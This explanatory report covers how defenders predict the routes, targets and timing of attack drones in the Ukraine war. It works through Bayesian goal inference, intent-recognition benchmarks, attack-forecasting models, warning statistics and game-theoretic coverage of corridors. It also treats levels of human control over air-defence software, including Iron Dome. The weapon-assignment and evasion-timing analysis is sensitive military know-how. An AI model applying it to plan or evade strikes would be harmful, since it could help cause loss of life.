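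Ukraine shoots down most of the drones, and when one is shot down on the way, nobody sees what it would have hit, so better record-keeping cannot supply the missing target. Developers can guess the target or train only on the drones that got through, but those may have got through because they flew different routes from the rest. Wreckage may help identify the target if investigators can read the stored waypoints.

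### Combining the two

Bayes' rule shows how to combine what the defender believed before a flight with what the drone then does. It starts with a prior probability P(g) for each target. The likelihood P(o | g) is the chance of seeing the observed movement o if g were the target. The updated probability is

P(g | o) = P(o | g) P(g) / Σ P(o | h) P(h),

where the sum runs over all targets h. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) takes the priors from learned preferences. For a drone, they can come from records of past attacks, while the likelihoods can come from route costs or from counts of how earlier drones behaved.

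Suppose past attacks suggest that a drone's target is a power station with probability 0.5, an airfield with probability 0.3 or a fuel depot with probability 0.2. The drone then makes a turn that is unusual on the way to the power station but common on the way to the airfield.

| Target | Prior | Likelihood of the turn | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
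| Airfield | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Fuel depot | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. After one turn, the airfield has moved from second place to a clear lead. The power station still has about a one in six chance of being the target, which may be enough to keep a gun team there if losing the station would be much worse than losing the airfield.

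Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, and developers can calculate them from route costs. If Δ is lowest for the airfield, 17 km higher for the depot and 45 km higher for the power station, a β of 0.04 per km gives almost exactly the same result. The result depends heavily on β, however. With β at 0.01, the power station remains the most likely target, at 40% to the airfield's 38%, and with β at 0.1 the airfield rises to 88%. Developers have to estimate β from past flights, so even the "computed" half of the method needs good records.

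The calculation can also produce too much confidence. If two radars report the same turn and the software treats the reports as independent evidence, it applies the likelihoods twice. The airfield's probability then rises from 62% to 82%, although the second report adds no new information about the plan. Leaving a possible target off the list also inflates the probabilities of the others, because they must add up to 100%. Reserving a prior probability of 10% for unlisted targets, with a likelihood of 0.3, lowers the airfield's probability from 62% to 56%.

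### How long a route can hide its target

An attacker can choose a route that suits several targets equally well for most of the way. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, showed that there is a limit to this. Around each target there is a radius within which it must look like the most probable one, however the attacker got there. For two possible targets g and g′ with equal priors, the radius around g is at least

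½ [c(g, g′) + c(s, g) − c(s, g′)].

If both targets are 200 km from the launch site and 60 km from each other, the radius is 30 km. A propeller drone covers that distance in ten minutes and a jet drone in three. If past attacks make g′ two and a half times as likely as g, and β is 0.04 per km, the radius around g shrinks to about 19 km. The attacker therefore gains time by choosing a target that seems unlikely based on past attacks.

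For targets 10 km apart, again with equal priors and equal distances from the launch site, the radius is only 5 km. A defender may therefore be able to identify the city a drone is heading for long before identifying the building. Knowing the city is useful for moving interceptor crews between regions, but much less useful for deciding which substation to protect.

Mass attacks make the problem harder because each track may have a different target. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) summarises an analysis by Texty, in which Russia typically launched hundreds of drones at once from several directions. Some formations followed a lead drone, so a single prediction about the leader applies to the whole group, whether it is right or wrong.

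### What tests of intent recognition have found

A real radar test comes from the University of Cambridge. Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, treat the next waypoint as a hidden point that pulls the drone towards it. Along each axis, the acceleration is

η(r − x) − ρv + random noise,

where x and v are the drone's position and velocity, r is the hidden waypoint, η is the strength of the pull and ρ is drag. The waypoint stays fixed for a while and then jumps. The software follows many hypotheses about when it jumped, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to those that match the radar data. Adding up the weights gives the probability that the drone is heading for any chosen area.

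The radar data came from demonstrations near the port of Antwerp, where a small DJI quadcopter surveyed a site. Estimating the waypoint as well as the motion slightly reduced the average position error, from 13.4 m to 12.6 m. In a separate test, the researchers drew an imaginary protected zone near the radar and examined two unidentified aircraft. The software correctly classified one as no threat. For the other, the estimated probability that it was heading for the zone passed 50% up to 20 to 30 seconds before it entered.

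Two aircraft are too few to establish a success rate. A propeller-driven Geran flying at 50 m/s covers 1.5 km in 30 seconds, which is enough warning to aim a gun but not to move one. The radar's range was only 7.5 km, so the test could not measure how well the method works over the tens of kilometres that matter for placing crews. The method has the advantage of needing hardly any training data and no list of possible targets.

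Unlike earlier work, it does not need a list of possible destinations. In *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions*, Ahmad, Murphy and colleagues (2015) take each possible destination in turn, assume that the path ends there, and calculate how well the partial track fits. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) allows the goal to change during the flight, and its experiments include a real quadcopter.

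Most studies that train a model to recognise intent use simulated flights. The largest recent example is the benchmark in *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026). It contains 990 simulated flights by small drones, generated by 22 flight programs and each labelled with one of five intents: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. The test flights come from programs not used in training. The researchers' model, AeroMIR, combines the radar track with one camera picture and identified the right intent in 71.56% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The best model that used only the track reached 67.85%.

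Defenders need to know a drone's intent before its flight ends, but the models did much worse early in a flight. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages over the five intents and falls with both misses and false alarms.

| Share of the radar track available | AeroMIR | Best track-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 59% | 53% |
| 75% | 67% | 57% |
| 100% | 70% | 62% |

AeroMIR recognised 94% of the strike flights but only 24% of the probes, which approach a boundary without committing to an attack. All these figures are less certain than 990 flights might suggest, because each test used five unseen programs, one per intent, with 45 variations of each. Misjudging one program could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. The intents also describe only the type of mission, so a duty officer who sees "strike" still does not know which of several power stations is the target.

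An audit by Su and Zhang (2026), *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, raises doubts about what models learn from the benchmark's video. A classifier based on the drone's appearance scored 0.66, while one based on how its outline moved across the picture scored 0.41. They conclude that the accuracy is consistent with memorised flight programs and static visual cues, and they found no sign that it depends on how fast a drone approaches.

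The audit is also limited because Su and Zhang trained their own classifiers on the benchmark and did not test AeroMIR. Their sample was so small that they could reliably detect only a strong correlation, of about 0.6 or more. In one of Chen and colleagues' own splits, the radar track alone scored 65% and the camera picture alone 39%, which suggests that movement matters when radar is available. Still, a real attack drone looks much the same whatever its target, so any accuracy that comes from appearance would do little to help predict its route.

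Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) report higher figures for other kinds of aircraft in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. Their method classified aircraft seen from a fighter jet as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious with 93% accuracy, and identified the type of aircraft correctly 88% of the time. When the evidence conflicts, it can assign belief to a group of types instead of forcing a single answer, which is useful when a wrong answer is worse than none. They generated the test data themselves because they found no public data set. Because they both defined hostile behaviour in the data and wrote the rules for detecting it, the method may well score lower against a real opponent.

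Bhutia and colleagues add that earlier military studies each used their own simulated battles and different labels, so their accuracy figures cannot be compared. *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) also reviews tests in a flight simulator and on wargame data. None of these studies tested a model on recorded flights of one-way attack drones, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often software could predict a Geran's target.

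### Route prediction in service

It is unclear whether the path-prediction software in Ukraine's Virazh and Safe Skies networks infers a drone's target or mainly extends its track along familiar routes. The joint Ukrainian and NATO model described by Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* instead forecasts the drone types, areas and time windows of attacks.

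Human analysts also make such predictions. In May 2025, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that Ukraine uses intelligence and analysis to predict the direction of strikes and moves its air defences beforehand, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ihnat told how the AFU air defense system is preparing*. He was speaking mainly about missiles, and one sign he mentioned was the activity of Russian strategic bombers at their airfields. Drone launches give less warning. The Texty analysis describes launchers disguised as civilian trucks, each able to fire up to five drones.

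Analysts also help decide where the sensors go. Yelizarov said that units used to choose their own radar positions, but the air force now places radars according to a common plan and moves them in response to previous strikes. This probably improves coverage of the routes Russia already uses. However, drones on new routes, which attackers can choose to avoid detection, are more likely to pass unrecorded, so a model trained on the records would underestimate how often Russia tries new routes.

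There is no published record of how often the analysts or the software predict the target correctly. The air force could build one by logging the target each predicted when a drone was still 50 or 100 km away and comparing it with where the drone struck. It should also log a simple baseline, such as the guess that tonight's drones will attack the same places as last night's. If the software is no more accurate than that baseline, its route data does not help it predict targets.

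## Forecasting where and when drones will attack

Route prediction can start only after a sensor detects a drone, which may be too late for a crew at the far end of the region to arrive in time. An attack forecast is made hours or days earlier and covers an area and a period rather than a particular aircraft. For example, it might give a 15 km stretch of the front a 40% chance of facing more than ten drones between 04:00 and 08:00.

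Planners need forecasts of where and when drones will attack because they cannot defend everything. The Snake Island Institute describes how Ukraine learned to prioritise critical infrastructure and population centres. A forecast can help planners decide where to station interceptor crews, when to rest them and where to send spare interceptors. Near the front, it can also help them time supply runs. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) concludes that Russian drones are probably having some of the effects of an interdiction campaign, in which aircraft strike targets just behind the front line.

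The best place to send a crew depends on how much damage each drone would do as well as how many drones are expected. Suppose planners expect ten drones over region A and six over region B, and have one crew that can stop five. If each drone that gets through does three times as much damage in B, the crew prevents three times as much damage by going to B.

### Turning records into probabilities

Developers often divide the map into sectors and time into periods such as hours. They build a table in which each row covers one sector during one period and lists the number of drones in the previous day and week, the wind, the visibility, the time of day and the state of the ground fighting. They then fit a model that relates these inputs to the number of drones observers recorded in that sector and period.

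One of the simplest models for counts is Poisson regression. It sets the expected number of drones to

λ = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are the inputs and the b's are the fitted parameters. If drones arrive independently of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Suppose a sector averages 0.5 drones an hour in clear weather, and the records show 60% fewer in fog. The chance of at least one drone in an hour is then 39% in clear weather and 18% in fog.

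Real attacks come in waves, which violates the Poisson model's assumption that attacks are independent. Even with the right average, the model will underestimate the chance of a night with no attacks and of a very heavy night, which planners worry about most.

### Model No. 13

Model No. 13 is the clearest public example of a model that forecasts attacks. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops new capabilities for the alliance, built it with the Armed Forces of Ukraine and the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC). They presented it in October 2026 at a seminar in Vilnius, alongside Model No. 32, which proposes and ranks options for Ukrainian artillery.

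According to Internetua's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі* (2026), which relays an announcement by Ukraine's defence ministry, Model No. 13 uses earlier data, the weather and the current situation on the battlefield. It estimates how intensively Russia will use drones, which types it will use, and where and when. It does not predict the paths of individual drones. It covers only drone use near the line of contact, so it does not forecast Geran attacks on Kyiv or the power grid.

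On the busiest parts of the front, where some drone is probably in the air at most hours, forecasting how many drones will come and of what type is more useful than forecasting whether any will. A battalion that expects twice the usual number of drones on Thursday morning can bring its supplies forward on Wednesday.

The model had not entered service when its makers presented it. Citing the General Staff, Alekseev (2026) reports in *Україна та НАТО розробили штучний інтелект для прогнозування атак дронів* that they had checked it on real data, refined it and prepared it for integration into the armed forces' situational-awareness systems. The most likely of these is the command system DELTA. Vivdych also mentions the test on real data but gives no result. No public account includes an accuracy figure, the size of the areas and time windows, or how far ahead the model predicts. It is also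 unclear whether the test data came from after the training period. Without that information, the check could have been anything from a demanding trial to a look at whether the output seemed reasonable.

Ukraine has tested at least one other forecasting model. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC)*, the Defence Forces received several AI models in 2025 to test on real data, for purposes that included forecasting threats to critical infrastructure. This is closer to the problem of long-range attacks, but the ministry gives no results for it either.

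### A model first built for birds

Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (June 2026) describes another of the command's models, which its technical adviser Talia Beech first developed to study endangered birds, in particular where they concentrate and how many there are. Beech then applied it to the movements of Russian forces. The model analyses activity at scale instead of following individuals, and the command expects it to help analysts understand the density and direction of that activity. In June the command and JATEC were still integrating it into DELTA.

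The bird model and Model No. 13 appear to be different models, although they share a developer and a partner. The June article does not mention Model No. 13, and the reports on Model No. 13 do not mention birds. Their outputs also differ, since one describes the movements of forces and the other estimates future drone use. The first could supply an input for the second, but neither organisation has said that it does.

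Drone records are incomplete because observers miss some drones, and ecologists have long dealt with the same problem when counting animals. If surveyors count 30 birds and know they usually detect half, their best estimate is 60. Suppose one sector of the front has good sensors and records 45 of the 50 drones that cross it, while a poorly covered sector records 30 of 100. A model fitted to the raw counts would rank the first sector as more dangerous, although the second faces twice as many drones. Allied Command Transformation does not explain how its model accounts for drones that sensors or observers miss.

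The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and it describes the project partly as a "cognitive signal" to Russian forces that NATO can monitor and understand them from far away. Because it is partly meant for those forces to read, it is weak evidence of how well the model works.

### What the Brave1 Dataroom is for

Press reports have also credited the Brave1 Dataroom with forecasting attacks. On 18 January 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, signed an agreement with the American software company Palantir to create it. Two days later, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote about the project after a visit to Kyiv. According to NV's summary of the column, *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror*, AI systems trained on the Dataroom's data would predict Russian attacks and direct cheap interceptors to stop them, and Ukraine could have the foundation of a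 nationwide autonomous air defence within six months. NV adds that Fedorov had earlier hoped to make Ukraine the first country able to predict and neutralise enemy attacks with AI.

The official descriptions are much narrower. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukrainian companies use the Dataroom to train and validate algorithms meant to help interceptor drones detect, classify and destroy targets. Fedorov wrote that the platform would focus on Shahed-type drones for now and might expand to other areas later. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* describes recordings of aerial targets made in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, also for recognising targets.

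Defence Matters compared the column with the official announcements and concluded that the Dataroom is a development platform. It also found no official commitment to the six-month timeline. Six months after the column's publication was July, and in September Ukraine stopped only about 55% of the jet-powered drones.

A model that forecasts attacks needs dated records of launches, routes, weather and targets. A thermal image can teach a model what a Shahed looks like from below, but it does not show when Russia will launch the next one. Ukraine has the dated records, and Hunder reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that the country already uses AI to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. The Dataroom could host a forecasting model one day, but public descriptions of it do not mention one.

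### How often a warning is right

Attacks on any given place are usually rare, so most warnings can be false even when a model predicts most attacks. Suppose attacks occur in 20 of 1,000 sector-hours, and a model warns of 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the hours without an attack. It would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of its warnings would be correct.

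| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No attack | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings (14%) are right. Quiet hours are so common that a modest error rate among them produces six times as many false alarms as correct warnings. The developer could still advertise the model as 90% accurate, since it is right in 898 of the 1,000 hours, but a model that never gave a warning would be 98% accurate.

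These warnings may still be worth having, because they raise the estimated chance of an attack from 2% to 14%. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L when an attack comes, it is worth taking when the probability of an attack is higher than C/L. At 14%, the loss has to be more than about seven times the cost. Telling a crew to keep its interceptors ready easily meets that condition, but taking a missile battery away from another city may not.

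Reducing false alarms would increase the share of correct warnings more than catching more attacks would. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 62% of warnings correct. If the model caught every attack but kept the 10% rate, only 17% of warnings would be correct.

The results also depend on where the developers test the model. The same two error rates would make 89% of the warnings correct in a sector with attacks in half of all hours, but fewer than 2% in a quiet sector with two attacks per 1,000 hours. The commander of a quiet sector would therefore learn very little from a single figure averaged over the whole front.

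### Calibration and baselines

Planners can use a probability more flexibly than a yes-or-no warning, provided that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that attacks occur in about 30% of the sector-hours given a 30% chance. Developers can check this by grouping past forecasts by probability and counting how many were followed by attacks. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecast that gives every hour a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated in the example above but wouldn't distinguish dangerous hours from safe ones.

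The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the attack came and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are the scores for a constant forecast and for two ways of turning the model's warnings into probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2% in every hour | 0.0196 |
| 14% after a warning, 0.5% otherwise | 0.0177 |
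| 80% after a warning, 0% otherwise | 0.0674 |

The calibrated version of the model scores about 10% better than the constant forecast. The last version wrongly uses the share of attacks caught as the chance that a warning is right, and it scores more than three times worse than the constant forecast, although it is based on the same warnings.

A constant forecast of 2% is too weak a baseline. Developers should at least compare their model with the average for the same sector and hour of the day, and with a forecast that tomorrow will be like today. A model that uses the weather should also beat the simple rule, already familiar to soldiers at the front, that small drones fly less in fog and high wind.

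A forecast can look much better than it is if it covers a large area or a long time window. If each sector has an independent 2% chance of being attacked in any given hour, the chance of at least one attack in a sector over a whole day is 38%. Across ten sectors it is more than 99%, so anyone could predict an attack somewhere in them tomorrow and almost always be right. The true figures would be somewhat lower because attacks cluster in time, but a published success rate still means little without the area and time window it covers.

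Forecasts become harder to score once people act on them. If a crew moves into a sector because of a warning, and the Russians notice and cancel the attack, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. If commanders send more sensors to the sectors with the most warnings, those sensors record more drones, and the next version of the model rates the same sectors as more dangerous. Developers can avoid both problems by running the model for a few weeks without showing its output to commanders, but if the model works, commanders will miss useful warnings during that time.

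### When the opponent changes

Even a well-calibrated model describes only how the opponent behaved when the data was collected. The arrival of jet-powered drones in the summer of 2026 shows how quickly that behaviour can change. According to the defence publisher Janes, about 15% of the long-range attack drones that Russia used in June were jet-powered. Owl Insight put the November share at about 44%.

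Ukrainian intelligence had some warning of this shift. In June, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to make half of these drones jet-powered, according to Janes. In August, the deputy head of defence intelligence, Vadym Skibitskyi, said that Russia was reorganising its factories to concentrate on the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Analysts could have added such reports to a forecast by hand weeks before the change appeared in the attack records.

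Forecasts rely partly on things that are hard for the attacker to change. Launch sites need preparation, power stations stay where they are, and bad weather grounds small drones. Factory output also limits the number of drones, but only over months. Gosselin-Malo cites Syrskyi's statement from January that Russia could produce more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day. That would be over 12,000 a month, nearly twice the number of launches that the Armed Forces of Ukraine counted in October. If both figures are roughly right and output did not fall in between, Russia could have saved thousands of drones for later, and analysts could not predict from production figures which night it will use them.

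Routes and timing are easier to change. An attacker who keeps losing drones along one river can send the next wave along another.

Decoys distort the records. For the price of one Russian-made Geran-2, Russia can fly three Gerbera decoys. If the training data does not separate decoys from armed drones, a few weeks of decoy flights can make a corridor look more important than it is. Counting only drones that investigators have confirmed from wreckage were armed would reduce this problem but would leave out drones that fell where nobody could examine them.

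Crews need a forecast more when drones are faster, because they must be in place beforehand, but the forecast is also less useful because each crew can cover less of the predicted sector. In the earlier example, a crew could reach a jet drone only from within about 4 km of its path, so one crew in the middle of a sector 30 km wide would cover about a quarter of it.

### A game with two corridors

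Game theory can help defenders judge how far to trust a forecast when the opponent reacts to them. Suppose drones can fly through two corridors, A and B, and the defender can cover only one. The defender shoots down a drone with probability 0.8 in the covered corridor and 0.2 in the other. In the past, 70% of the drones took corridor A.

If the defender always covers A, the average probability of interception is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is the best possible result as long as the attacker's habits last. Once the attacker notices and sends every drone through B, the probability falls to 0.2.

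The defender can instead choose at random each night which corridor to cover. If the probability of covering A is q, the defender intercepts a drone in A with probability 0.2 + 0.6q and a drone in B with probability 0.8 − 0.6q. At q = 0.5 both probabilities are 0.5, so the attacker gains nothing by switching corridors. At any other value of q, the attacker has a corridor where the probability of interception is below 0.5.

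| Probability of covering A | Interception while 70% of drones use A | Interception after a switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compared with random coverage, following the forecast gains 0.12 per drone while the attacker keeps to the same pattern and loses 0.30 per drone from the time the attacker switches until the defender responds. If the number of drones is the same every night, following the forecast is worthwhile only if the pattern lasts at least two and a half times as long as the defender takes to respond. A defender who needs ten nights to notice the switch and move the crews should follow the forecast only if the pattern is likely to last 25 nights or more.

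If sensors cover both corridors, the defender should notice the switch quickly. If drones were still taking corridor B only 30% of the time, the chance that five independently routed drones in a row would all take it would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Moving radars and crews will probably take longer than detecting the change. If corridor B has few sensors, however, the drones that switched may seem to have disappeared, and the defender could mistake the new route for a lull in attacks.

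Random coverage works even if the attacker knows the probabilities the defender is using, but it fails if the attacker finds out which corridor the defender has chosen on a given night. A crew that stays in place for a week gives reconnaissance drones time to find it, and an operator with a live link could redirect a drone after seeing where the defenders are. The defender therefore has to choose again before the attacker can locate the defenders and replan, which is easier with a truck and a machine gun than with a large radar.

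An equal split is right only when the corridors matter equally. If a drone that gets through B does twice as much damage as one that gets through A, the defender minimises the worst-case expected damage by covering B on 78% of nights. This calculation requires an estimate of each target's value but not a forecast of the attacker's habits.

### AI on the attacker's side

There is little public evidence on how Russia uses AI to plan strikes. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that AI was almost absent from the front line in 2022, when Russia used it mainly to spread false information. According to the article, software began to take over some of the analysis of aerial reconnaissance in 2023. Russia also claimed to have added AI to its Lancet-3 attack drone, but the only support for this came from promotional videos and Russian media reports.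 Kostenko later reported that Russia plans drone routes with AI, which gives defenders more reason to expect the routes to change but does not establish how much of the planning is automated.

Faster analysis of reconnaissance would shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. A forecast based on last week's fighting would then go out of date sooner.

Automated route planning could help or hurt the defender. If a program always picks the lowest-risk route, anyone who can estimate its inputs can predict its choice, and it may be more consistent than a tired officer. Choosing at random among several good routes leaves much less of a pattern to learn. People do this badly because they tend to alternate too regularly, but software can do it properly. If Russian planners use such software, the defender's records will still show which routes are possible, but not which ones the drones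 will take on a given night.

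## Which decisions the machine takes between prediction and firing

How much a defence against drones leaves to people depends on what happens after it predicts a route. An officer can see the route on a map and ignore it, or software can use it to launch an interceptor without human approval. The degree of human control can also differ from one step to the next.

### Levels of automation

The standard way to describe these differences comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* in 2000. They divided the work that people and computers share into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For the choice of action there is a scale of ten levels, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces.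 In slightly different words, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person |
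| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if the program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

In the engagement chain, detection gathers information, while tracking, identification and every kind of prediction analyze it. Weapon assignment and the decision to fire are choices of action, and launching and steering an interceptor carry out those choices. Software can therefore do all the predicting by itself while the choice of action stays at level 1.

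The biggest change on the scale comes between levels 5 and 6, where an officer's failure to respond goes from preventing a shot to allowing it. Suppose an officer has five seconds for each proposed shot and, in a heavy attack, gets to only half of the proposals in time. At level 5, the software doesn't fire at the other half of the drones, but at level 6 it does, even though nobody has judged whether it should.

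The scale is useful for recording who does what, but less useful for predicting how well a crew will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another human-factors researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between their predictions and real life.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy documents mostly use three coarser categories. With a human in the loop, an operator must approve every launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself within set limits once someone has activated it, while an operator watches and can abort the attack. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses these two definitions for air defence. Human Rights Watch defines the third category, human-out-of-the-loop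 weapons, as those that select targets and use force without any human input or interaction.

For the decision to fire, "in the loop" covers levels 1 to 5, "on the loop" is level 6 and "out of the loop" is roughly levels 8 to 10. Level 7 counts as "on the loop" only if the crew can still call the weapon off after launch, which is possible with many interceptors but not with a shell. Human Rights Watch also treats a weapon as effectively "out of the loop" when supervision is very limited. That seems right, since an operator who has no time to use a veto cannot stop the weapon from firing.

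A single label for a whole system, such as "human in the loop", usually describes only the last decision, whether to fire. At one command post, an officer compares reports from several sensors, judges which tracks are decoys and tells a crew to fire. At another, software identifies the decoys, predicts the drones' targets and chooses the weapons, and the officer approves or rejects each proposal. Both posts have a human in the loop, but at the second, the software doesn't propose firing at an armed drone it has mistaken for a decoy, so the officer may not notice that there was a decision to make.

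The label can also change during an attack. SIPRI reports that crews of missile defence systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome choose between the two modes according to the threat and the circumstances.

The next table shows how five kinds of system divide the work. The last column gives an approximate level for the decision to fire. The makers of the two Ukrainian interceptors have published little about their software, so the description of what those systems predict is an inference from how they fly.

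| System | What it predicts | What the software does | What a person does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack forecast | Where, when and how heavily drones will come | Displays the estimate | Plans the defence | 1 |
| Iron Dome, with approval | Where a rocket will land | Proposes an interceptor and a launcher | Approves the launch | 5 |
| P1-Sun Long interceptor | The target's next position in the camera picture | Marks the target, then follows it | Flies the approach, turns on tracking and decides to attack | 4 |
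| Interceptor in the Kharkiv test | Where to meet the drone | Flies there, recognises the target and homes in | Selects the target and orders the attack | 2 |
| Phalanx gun | Whether an object will hit the ship | Selects the target and fires | Activates the gun, watches and can stop it | 6 or 7 |

### Weapon assignment

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that decision-support software can describe a situation, predict how it will develop, or recommend an action. An attack forecast such as Model No. 13 makes a prediction but doesn't recommend an action, so planners still have to decide whether a 40% chance of a heavy attack justifies moving a crew.

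Weapon-assignment software goes on to the third. It needs an estimate of the damage Vᵢ that each drone i will do if it gets through, and of the probability pᵢⱼ that weapon j will shoot it down. If every drone gets one weapon, the best assignment is the one that minimises the total expected damage,

Σ Vᵢ(1 − pᵢⱼ).

Suppose two drones are approaching and the defenders have one missile, which hits with probability 0.9, and one machine-gun team, which hits with probability 0.3. Drone 2 is certain to attack a rail junction, where it would do 50 units of damage. Drone 1 is heading for either a substation (100 units) or a warehouse (10 units). The route model gives the substation a probability of 0.6, so the expected damage from drone 1 is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. Then drone 1 turns, and the model lowers the substation's probability to 0.2.

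| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage if drone 1 gets through | 64 | 28 |
| Total with the missile for drone 1 and the gun for drone 2 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Total with the missile for drone 2 and the gun for drone 1 | 49.8 | 24.6 |

Before the turn, the missile should go to drone 1, and after it to drone 2. Neither the weapons nor the value of the targets has changed, only the predicted route. (A real turn might also take drone 1 out of the gun team's reach, which would change the probabilities of a hit as well.)

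The assignment switches when the probability that the substation is the target falls below 44%. At 45%, the two options differ by less than 1% in expected damage, but the software still recommends one of them. The officer can tell that the choice is close, and use other information to decide, only if the screen shows the probability as well as "missile to drone 1". In the earlier example of a power station and an airfield, changing the parameter β alone changed which target ranked first, so a setting that the officer may never have heard of can determine where the missile goes.

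People also have to decide beforehand whether a substation is worth two rail junctions, and how much an interceptor is worth if the crew may need it against a cruise missile an hour later. With assignment software, whoever enters the values makes these judgements instead of the duty officer, possibly months before the attack.

A computer suits this step because ten weapons can be paired with ten drones in more than 3.6 million ways. Standard algorithms find the best pairing almost instantly, while an officer could compare only a few before the drones moved.

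### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

Iron Dome, which Israel has used against rockets since 2011, shows how software can turn a prediction into a proposed shot. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, it plots where each rocket will land and marks those that threaten a protected area. Within a few seconds it compares more than 800 ways of intercepting each marked rocket, using different interceptors, launchers and units. It also observes limits such as no-fire zones and the safety of friendly aircraft. It then proposes one solution for the operator's approval. The operator can instead pick another or order a particular launcher to fire.

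Accounts differ on the human role in Iron Dome. The Israeli military (IDF) article *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* says soldiers have less than seven seconds to decide. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, a lieutenant described approving the interceptors, sometimes with only three to five seconds to consider everything. By contrast, *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (Raviv, 2018) says an automated system would make the choice entirely against short-range rockets and mortars from Gaza, because nobody would have time to press a button.

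These accounts are compatible if the crews switch modes, as SIPRI reports. Raviv also describes what the engineers intended when they built the system, whereas the lieutenant was describing recent duty. But an army has an interest in saying that its soldiers decide. It is safest to conclude that officers approve at least some launches and that the public cannot know how many.

The decision not to fire is probably more automated than the decision to fire. The search for an interception starts only when the software has marked a rocket as a threat, so a rocket that it expects to land in a field produces no proposal. The operator can override this, but has to notice the rocket first. Such cases are the majority. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by an American think tank, reports that about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells were fired at Israel in the summer of 2014. The defenders identified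 around 800 as threats to populated areas and shot down 735. (The Israeli military's article gives about 1,200 interceptions for the same conflict, so these numbers are rough.)

Leaving four out of five rockets alone is reasonable because their landing points are predictable. Once its motor has burnt out, an unguided rocket is subject only to gravity and air resistance. Ignoring the air, a rocket at height h with an upward speed u and a horizontal speed s will hit the ground after

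t = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

seconds, at a horizontal distance of s × t, where g is 9.81 m/s². At a height of 2,000 m, with an upward speed of 150 m/s and a horizontal speed of 200 m/s, a rocket has 41 seconds left and will land 8.1 km away. If the radar's estimates of both speeds are off by about 2 m/s, the landing point is off by about 100 m. That is precise enough to distinguish a town from the fields around it.

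The same method does not work for a drone. The turning drone from the track-prediction example would be almost 1.9 km from its straight-line prediction after 40 seconds. More importantly, a rocket's present motion determines where it comes down, but a drone over empty fields may have hours of fuel left and a waypoint that takes it to a city. Software cannot class such a drone as harmless, but it can give the drone a low priority for the moment and check again a minute later, by which time a jet drone has flown 10 km.

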